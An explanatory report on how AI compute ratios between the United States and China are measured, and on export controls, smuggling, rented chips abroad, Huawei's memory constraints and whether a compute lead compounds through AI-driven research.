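# Compute ratios between rival AI powers, and whether a three-to-one lead is a strategic advantage

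## What a compute ratio compares

A compute ratio is the amount of compute one party holds divided by the amount another holds. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and in practice it consists of specialised chips in data centres. The two parties are usually the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly seven to one. A lower figure, three to one, also appears in the policy debate. It is a good test case because some arguments for the value of a lead hold at ten to one but not at three to one.

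### Chips, training and inference

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying matrices, or large grids of numbers. The chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, doing many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators.

Training is the computation that produces a model. The computer makes a prediction from some data, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Developers also run many smaller experiments before the final run, which also require chips. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A developer pays for training once per model, but inference costs grow with every user and task. A frontier model is one at or near the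 highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Analysts usually add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's peak, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are a coarse format, but they are good enough for much AI work. The H100's peak is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

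The unit is based on a chip's peak performance on paper and leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. Yet it holds about 75 per cent more data in its fast memory and moves that data about 40 per cent faster, which helps a good deal when memory limits a large model's speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit with a similar caution. The omission matters particularly for China because the H200 is the chip Washington has been arguing over.

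The US government has its own unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An export rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million of these units. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s.

### Stocks, additions and owners

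A country's compute stock is all the working AI compute it holds at a given date, and its yearly additions are the compute it gains in twelve months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents early in 2026. That figure counts chips delivered, so it includes some not yet installed, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the total.

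Fast growth can also change a ratio between stocks quickly. Suppose one country holds 10 units and the other holds 1. Over the next year the leader adds 15 units and the follower adds 5, a ratio of three to one. The stocks are then 25 and 6, so the lead has shrunk from ten to one to about four to one. If the leader's stock grows 2.5 times again the following year, and additions stay at three to one, the lead falls to 3.4 to one. A ratio is therefore almost useless without a date and a note on whether it compares stocks or additions.

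A compute ratio also depends on how chips are assigned to countries. A server may stand in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and be used by a customer in Beijing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts machines by location and warns that location does not determine who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts by owner, although most frontier developers rent the chips they use. A count by location also leaves out the compute China rents in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, had expected this to make up nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

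### Why people count compute

Talent, data and algorithms also matter to AI, but nobody has a good unit for them. Analysts can estimate the number of chips from company accounts, customs records and satellite pictures of the cooling equipment on data centre roofs. These estimates are still rough, and most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate. A ratio combines the errors in both totals. If the American and Chinese totals each had that margin, and the errors were independent, a measured ratio of three to one would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.7 and 5.3.

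Compute is also scarce. An accelerator needs advanced logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging step that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain as spending on AI chips reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A chip in use by one laboratory is unavailable to every other, unlike an idea, which a rival can learn without making it any less useful to the people who had it first.

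The remaining reason is that capability has risen with compute. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that capability has scaled with compute for more than a decade and that most of the gains have come from using more of it. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their chips. The trend itself is fairly uncontroversial. But it describes a period when everybody's compute and methods were improving together, so it does not establish what happens when two rivals hold different amounts of compute at the same date.

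### The export controls since October 2022

American export controls explain part of the gap between the two countries. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses such exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rule to chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below its limits. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, and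 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026. In November BIS tightened its policy again. Its new rule, described in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and it extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported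 that Nvidia disclosed the day after the rule's release that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, having sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, contrast this admission with the company's insistence that it had followed the rules. Chinese buyers still cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips. It is unclear whether licensed H200 sales will resume and how strictly BIS will enforce the rule on rented compute.

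### Three ways to arrive at three to one

The simplest way to compare two countries' compute is to count their chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, and described this as a three-fold advantage. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. More than half of the chips it does include are Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market under the export rules, so the gap in compute was wider than three to one, as CSIS pointed out. If the average American chip performed twice as many operations as the average Chinese one, the ratio in H100-equivalents would be six to one. Applying the three-to-one chip ratio to a rule about training compute therefore confuses two different units.

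A three-to-one lead can also refer to the largest project in each country, even when the national ratio is much higher. The project ratio equals the national ratio multiplied by the share of the leader's compute in its largest project and divided by the same share for the follower. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. If the largest American developer has a fifth of its country's total and Beijing gathers two-thirds of China's into one project, the American project has 2 units and the Chinese project 0.67, which is three to one. CSIS considers the concentration of compute more important than national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia currently has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But sites are only a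 rough guide to projects, because one developer can draw on several of them.

The figure may also describe a future in which exports loosen or Chinese production grows. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington approved exports of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's leading chip, the advantage would fall below four to one. In the most aggressive scenario, which also included comparable chips from other American companies, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States. These ratios compare the compute added in one year, so the ratio of total compute would have taken longer to change.

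Chinese production looks like a much slower way to reach three to one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Three to one would take about 33 per cent, and more if the comparison included the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Approvals up to May 2026 covered less than a third of that number. On these estimates, whether the ratio falls to three to one within a few years depends mostly on what Washington allows and what smugglers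 can bring in, and the rules of November 2026 make such a fall less likely.

### Better models, more use, power over a rival

People who argue about compute often run together three claims that need separate evidence. Anthropic's paper makes all of them within a few pages.

One claim is that more compute gives better models, through both training and the experiments that lead up to it. Three times the compute does not produce a model three times as good, since capability has no unit for that comparison. The advantage is easier to express as a capability lag, the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. The follower can close that gap as its own stock of compute grows or as better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. It can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's.

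The claim that more compute gives more use of models is about inference, where the arithmetic is more direct. If two countries have the same model and equally efficient software, the one with three times the compute can run three times as many copies. The value of the extra copies depends on how much useful work there is for them to do.

A country has to divide its chips between training and inference. If it has three units and uses two for inference, it has one left for training, and a rival with only one unit can match that by using it entirely for training. If the leader has ten units and divides them in the same proportion, it has 3.3 for training and stays well ahead.

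A better model, or a larger number of running copies, gives a country power over a rival only if it turns into military, economic or intelligence strength before the rival catches up or finds a way to deter its use. That depends on politics and war as much as on computers. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a real advantage for as long as the lag lasted. A decisive advantage is a larger lead, one that lets one side impose outcomes the other can neither prevent nor deter.

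People who accept the same counts can still disagree about how much a compute lead matters, and they hold roughly four views. Some expect the lead to compound, because AI systems are doing more and more of AI research and the side with more chips can run more of them. Others compare the largest single projects instead of national totals, because a country far behind overall may still gather enough chips in one place to train a frontier model. A third group thinks the lead will matter mainly through the amount of work AI systems can do for a country's companies and armed forces, even if both sides' models are about equally good. A fourth doubts that chips deserve so much attention, since know-how, plentiful energy and quick adoption can offset a deficit in compute.

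## How large the lead is and how fast it could change

Published figures for the American lead in AI compute range from about 3:1 to 31:1. Analysts disagree less about how many chips exist than this spread suggests. They differ in which unit they use, how they assign chips to countries, whether they count the whole stock or one year's additions, and whether they include all AI compute or only the part that can train a frontier model.

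### Why the published counts disagree

The CSIS ratio of three to one counts chips, so it understates the gap in computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI import data showing that from 2022 to June 2026 China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. The average chip in China therefore had about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. That supports doubling the CSIS ratio to six to one, which is close to Epoch AI's seven to one for computing power, so the two ratios differ mostly because they use different units.

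Assigning chips to countries is harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* sorted machines by location and found about 75 per cent of the performance in its database in the United States and 15 per cent in China, or five to one. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an independent tally of Epoch AI's cluster data, used the 482 clusters with a known location and performance and found 77.6 and 10.8 per cent, or seven to one. Both results depend on which machines outsiders can find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

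Counting by owner gives a much wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent. That is a ratio of about 14 to one, without counting other American companies. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five American companies owned about 14.2 million and Chinese companies a little over one million. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents lowers the ratio to about eight to one. Also adding the roughly one million that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad lowers it to about five to one.

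The American share of new supply can also differ from its share of the stock. According to Banyan Hill's account of the import data, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new AI compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Spending gives a similar ratio to the import figures. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that capital spending in 2026 will be about $764 billion for the large American cloud companies and $102 billion for the Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5 to one. IFP's forecasts for 2026 also count only new supply, which is why a change in export policy changes them so much.

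Some analysts leave out chips that are of little use for frontier training, which needs large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, separately counts clusters with more than 2,000 chips. Its figures imply that Chinese firms could use about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in such clusters, out of roughly six million in all. Heffernan reports that IFP uses a figure of about 16 to one for the American advantage in training compute.

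| Count | Date | What it compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | End of 2025 (forecast) | Number of accelerators | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2025 | Performance of known clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Visuals for Humans | Up to 2025 | Peak 16-bit operations of known clusters, by location | 77.6% | 10.8% | 7 |
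| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power delivered, by destination | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Computing power, by owner | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | H100-equivalents that China owns, smuggled or rents | About 14.4 million (72% of the world total) | 2.8 million | 5 |
| IFP, by way of Heffernan | 2026 | Training compute | Not given | Not given | 16 |
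| IFP, no exports or smuggling | 2026 (forecast) | One year's new compute | Not given | Not given | 31 |
| IFP, B30A exports allowed | 2026 (forecast) | One year's new compute | Not given | Not given | Under 4 |

The ChinaTalk count comes closest to what Chinese developers can use, but it is also among the least certain. It adds up about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 that it smuggled in, 904,000 that it made and 1.03 million that it rented. The total has a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the United States held 14.4 million, the ratio could be anywhere from eight to one down to three to one, though it would be as low as three to one only if smuggling and renting were both near the top of their ranges. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and reached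 nearly the same total. Both methods are rough, so they may have agreed partly by luck, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

The Chinese government publishes its own totals, but they are hard to convert into H100 equivalents. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. If they are 8-bit operations, which the H100 performs twice as fast, it equals only 0.8 million. The 16-bit reading fits better with ChinaTalk's own figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

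### What memory does to the ratio

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, which is a reasonable guide to training capacity. Inference is often limited instead by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of memory. To produce each piece of text, the chip has to fetch billions of the model's stored numbers and do only a few simple calculations on each. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that for most inference the arithmetic circuits spend their time waiting for this data.

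Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic operations can double a country's apparent purchases. One forecast of the chips China would acquire in 2026 came to about 320,000 B300-equivalents by operations and about 670,000 by bandwidth. The B300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200. The forecast assumed that H200s would supply about 60 per cent of the compute and Huawei's Ascend chips about a quarter, and both compare better with a B300 in bandwidth than in arithmetic. If the United States had acquired 3.2 million B300s in the same year, its lead in new compute would have been ten to one by operations but less than five to one by bandwidth.

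Inference depends on more than bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which its *AI chips* describes as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, each request comes with 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier context and adds about 1,000 new ones. The system has already processed the earlier context and keeps the results in memory. A chip with more memory can hold more of these histories, and higher bandwidth lets it read them faster. Fast links let several chips share a large model, and low-precision arithmetic also helps.

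By this index, one GB300 (Nvidia's B300 in a system with its own central processor) is worth eight H200s. It is worth about 2.5 by 8-bit operations and about 1.7 by memory bandwidth. If the United States had four million GB300s and China had one million H200s, the American lead would be ten to one by operations, less than seven to one by bandwidth and 32 to one by the index. Taking memory into account can therefore make the American lead look smaller or larger, depending on the measure.

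The lead in actual chip stocks is probably also larger on the index than in peak operations. Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for this kind of inference in mid-2026, but half of its peak operations, and Chinese developers can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. World capacity on the index grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. But the index is a calculation that ignores software quality, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the chip delivered about half the predicted output.

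H100-equivalents may understate China's capacity for inference because of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but strong memory. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

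### Huawei and high-bandwidth memory

Huawei makes roughly three-quarters of China's domestic AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's lead is about four to one in number of chips, but its chips are also about seven times as powerful by their specifications. Measured in H100-equivalents, its lead is about 26 to one, or 23 million against 880,000. Google's chips widen the gap. Broadcom, which builds them with Google, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

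Huawei's production is limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor, with thousands of very short connections between them. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will probably use slower memory of the kind found in phones, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggled parts. Huawei's 2026 output therefore overstates what China can produce without foreign memory.

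Chinese HBM production is growing fast from a tiny base. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese HBM in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to nine times over the same period, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the machines it would need to make much denser chips. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a total computing power advantage of about 200 to one in 2026 and 100 to one in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, the advantage would be 71 to one and then 32 to one.

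These forecasts cover only Huawei, and Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese chip designers will get 25 to 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, their output would equal a third to a half of Huawei's, which would hardly change the national ratio. Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. A forecast so far ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the error would have to be larger than that for Chinese factories to bring the ratio near three to one this decade.

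### H200 sales and what they displace

Licensed imports can narrow the lead much faster. The nearly 900,000 chips that Washington had approved by May would provide as much compute as everything Huawei makes in 2026, if all of them arrived and each was about as powerful as an H200. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping licensed chips to China has closed the largest expected source of new Chinese compute, at least for now.

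How much a chip sale changes the ratio depends on who would otherwise have bought the chip. Suppose the United States holds ten units of compute, China holds one, and Nvidia has one more to sell. The ratio becomes 11 to one if an American company buys it, but ten to two, or five to one, if a Chinese company does. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how much new AI compute can be built, because new factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026). If so, many of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers. Because the H200 is an older design, Nvidia may be able to make some on production lines that its newest chips do not use, but they would still need scarce memory.

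Most H200s imported over the next few years would probably add to China's stock of chips rather than displace Huawei's, because Huawei is likely to sell nearly everything it makes whether or not they arrive. Its memory supply limits how many chips it can make, and Chinese companies are short of compute. If Huawei had spare capacity, each H200 would replace one or two of its sales, and China's total would rise by less than the amount imported.

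An American export licence sets an upper limit on chip sales to China, and the Chinese government may prefer to keep them well below it. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Chinese regulators have also told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

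### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, the researchers counted chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing or left their declared route, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, their central estimate was 530,000. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each might handle and added an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

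The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists may have found as little as 10 per cent of it or as much as 80 per cent. That would mean between about a fifth and more than half of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was smuggled. A single case can change such estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

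Trade records offer some evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

Chip smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 on Epoch AI's central estimates, partly because smugglers switched to the more powerful Blackwells. Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, since Nvidia will not service them and ChinaTalk questions how well they work in large clusters. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that smugglers could bring in the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

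### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent time abroad on advanced AI chips that US export controls barred them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as Washington tightened its controls on China. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, apparently legally. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice.

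ChinaTalk's November article estimates that rented chips supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which was about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute and a third of the compute suitable for frontier training. Much of this capacity was new. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. In the spring, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese developers could train large models on rented chips so far away. It now cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories must have rented those chips or used smuggled ones.

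The November rule could cut this supply sharply. It covers access through intermediaries and linked data centres that together exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts serving large Chinese customers. A supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are, and it may not simply go ahead if the data centre refuses to answer.

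But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of the largest cluster of rented compute could fall outside the rule. In ChinaTalk's model, each further 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops would, by the end of 2028, delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of frontier compute by a little more than a month.

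The first effects may already be visible. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report of unused capacity in Asian data centres. These are early press accounts, and Chinese customers may still find other intermediaries.

### From ten to one to three to one

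To cut a ten-to-one American lead in compute to three to one, China would have to add the equivalent of about 23 per cent of the American stock, assuming that stock did not grow. If the United States has ten units and China has one, China needs 3.33 units, so it must add 2.33. With an American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents, that is about 3.4 million.

China could come close to that in a single year if everything went its way. Suppose that in 2026 it had received all 900,000 licensed chips, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, another 480,000 from smugglers and the 700,000 that appeared in Johor and Batam. Those almost three million would raise China's stock from 1.44 million to 4.4 million, and an unchanged American stock would be 3.3 times as large.

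But the American stock is growing quickly. If the United States received 78 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, its stock would reach about 32 million even without any new Google or Amazon chips. At the end of this very good year for China, the ratio would be about seven to one.

The faster the American stock of compute grows, the more China has to add to reach a ratio of three to one. If the American stock grows 2.5 times in a year, from ten units to 25, China needs to go from one unit to 8.3. It would have to add 7.3 units while the United States adds 15, or about half as much. Over two years, with the same annual American growth, it would have to add about 38 per cent as much. Only IFP's scenarios with large exports of Blackwell-class chips come near those proportions. A sharp slowdown in American building would also make three to one easier to reach, because China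 would need far fewer chips.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls widen the ratio now but create a stronger competitor later. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI takes this argument seriously for software. Nvidia's software, CUDA, improved partly because leading AI developers placed heavy demands on it, and Chinese laboratories could do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. They may also be more willing than American laboratories to share details of their models with a chip designer.

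There are signs that this is happening. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper, after Washington stopped H20 sales. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai offered an unnamed model for free, with capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, and later revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash running on Chinese chips. *Čínská AI s novou výhodou*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, presents this as the result that Nvidia and independent experts had warned about. The release is good evidence that Chinese chips can serve a model to a great many users, but it does not show whether they can train a frontier model. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

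The opposing argument is that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Keeping H200s out of China brings it more customers, but not more memory or better lithography machines, both of which are restricted by separate American controls. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Much of Huawei's recent output also depended on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

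Relative prices have also moved against Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price, so the two offered the same computing power per dollar. For the current generation, Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, but about the same memory bandwidth. Any boost the export controls have given Huawei has not been enough for it to keep up in arithmetic per dollar.

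It is also unclear whether selling more chips to China would weaken Beijing's push for a domestic industry. Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington had loosened its rules, which suggests that it wants a domestic industry in any case. The critics' argument is strongest for software, where scarcity gives Chinese engineers a reason to make Ascends work, and weakest for the volume of chips, because a memory shortage limits how many Huawei can make. The argument could become stronger around 2030, when Chinese memory production may have grown enough that Huawei needs customers and imported Nvidia chips could take sales from it.

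## The view that a compute lead compounds through AI research labour

Some people expect the American lead in AI to keep growing even if the ratio between the two countries' chips never changes. They argue that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with each chip. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research, and they run on the same chips. If they could do all of it, a country could add to its research labour (the work of human researchers, or of AI systems able to do the same work) by switching on more chips.

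### The case for compounding

Anthropic argues that finding cleverer methods takes compute, in reply to the common objection that Chinese developers who are short of chips will find such methods. A new way of training may seem promising in theory and fail in practice, so researchers have to try it on real models, and a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas in a month. Anthropic adds that frontier models will increasingly do this research themselves and help to build their successors. It concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI, which it thinks could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also expects advanced models to speed up semiconductor research, in which case a lead in AI could in turn improve the supply of chips. Anthropic has a large ratio in mind, citing an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States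 about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, argues in *Why America Wins* that in the end "it all comes down to compute". In the group's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, which critics thought underrated Chinese talent. The group accepts for the sake of argument that China might come to have two to four times as much research talent as the United States, but replies that research is short of chips more than of people. In its model, a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times faster, even if every addition is as productive as the best human researchers, because the added researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. It also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

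This reply supports the view that compute matters, but it also gives a reason to doubt that AI research labour will make a lead compound. If AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, running more of these researchers adds little, and the country with more chips gains mainly by running more experiments.

Step by step, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. A developer with more compute can run more experiments. Observed.
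2. More experiments yield more and better algorithms. Observed in part: developers do find improvements this way, but nobody agrees on how much each extra experiment adds.
3. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Observed. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, put the price of a million tokens of GPT-4-style output at roughly $40 at first and $0.10 less than two years later.
4. AI systems will come to do most or all AI research. Predicted. They already do part of it under human supervision.
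5. The country with more chips will then have more research labour. Predicted, though it follows almost directly once AI systems can do the research.
6. More research labour will make progress faster. Predicted, and estimates of the effect differ widely.
7. The leader will be able to build on its discoveries before the follower has them too. Predicted, and AI Futures itself has doubts.

Compounding depends heavily on whether the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. Suppose two countries start with the same algorithms and keep a three-to-one ratio of hardware. Each country's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the leader's algorithms become four times as efficient each year and the follower's three times, the ratio of effective compute rises from three to one to four to one after a year, 5.3 to one after two and 7.1 to one after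 three. Now suppose the follower can copy every improvement six months after the leader finds it. The leader's algorithms double in efficiency in six months, so the follower's are never less than half as efficient. The leader's advantage then grows at first but levels off, and the ratio never exceeds six to one.

AI Futures expects a lot of copying. Companies learn by reading their rivals' papers, using their models and hiring their staff, which AI Futures says is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Better security would slow the leaks, but AI Futures warns that many researchers would quit if a government put them on a military base and took away their phones.

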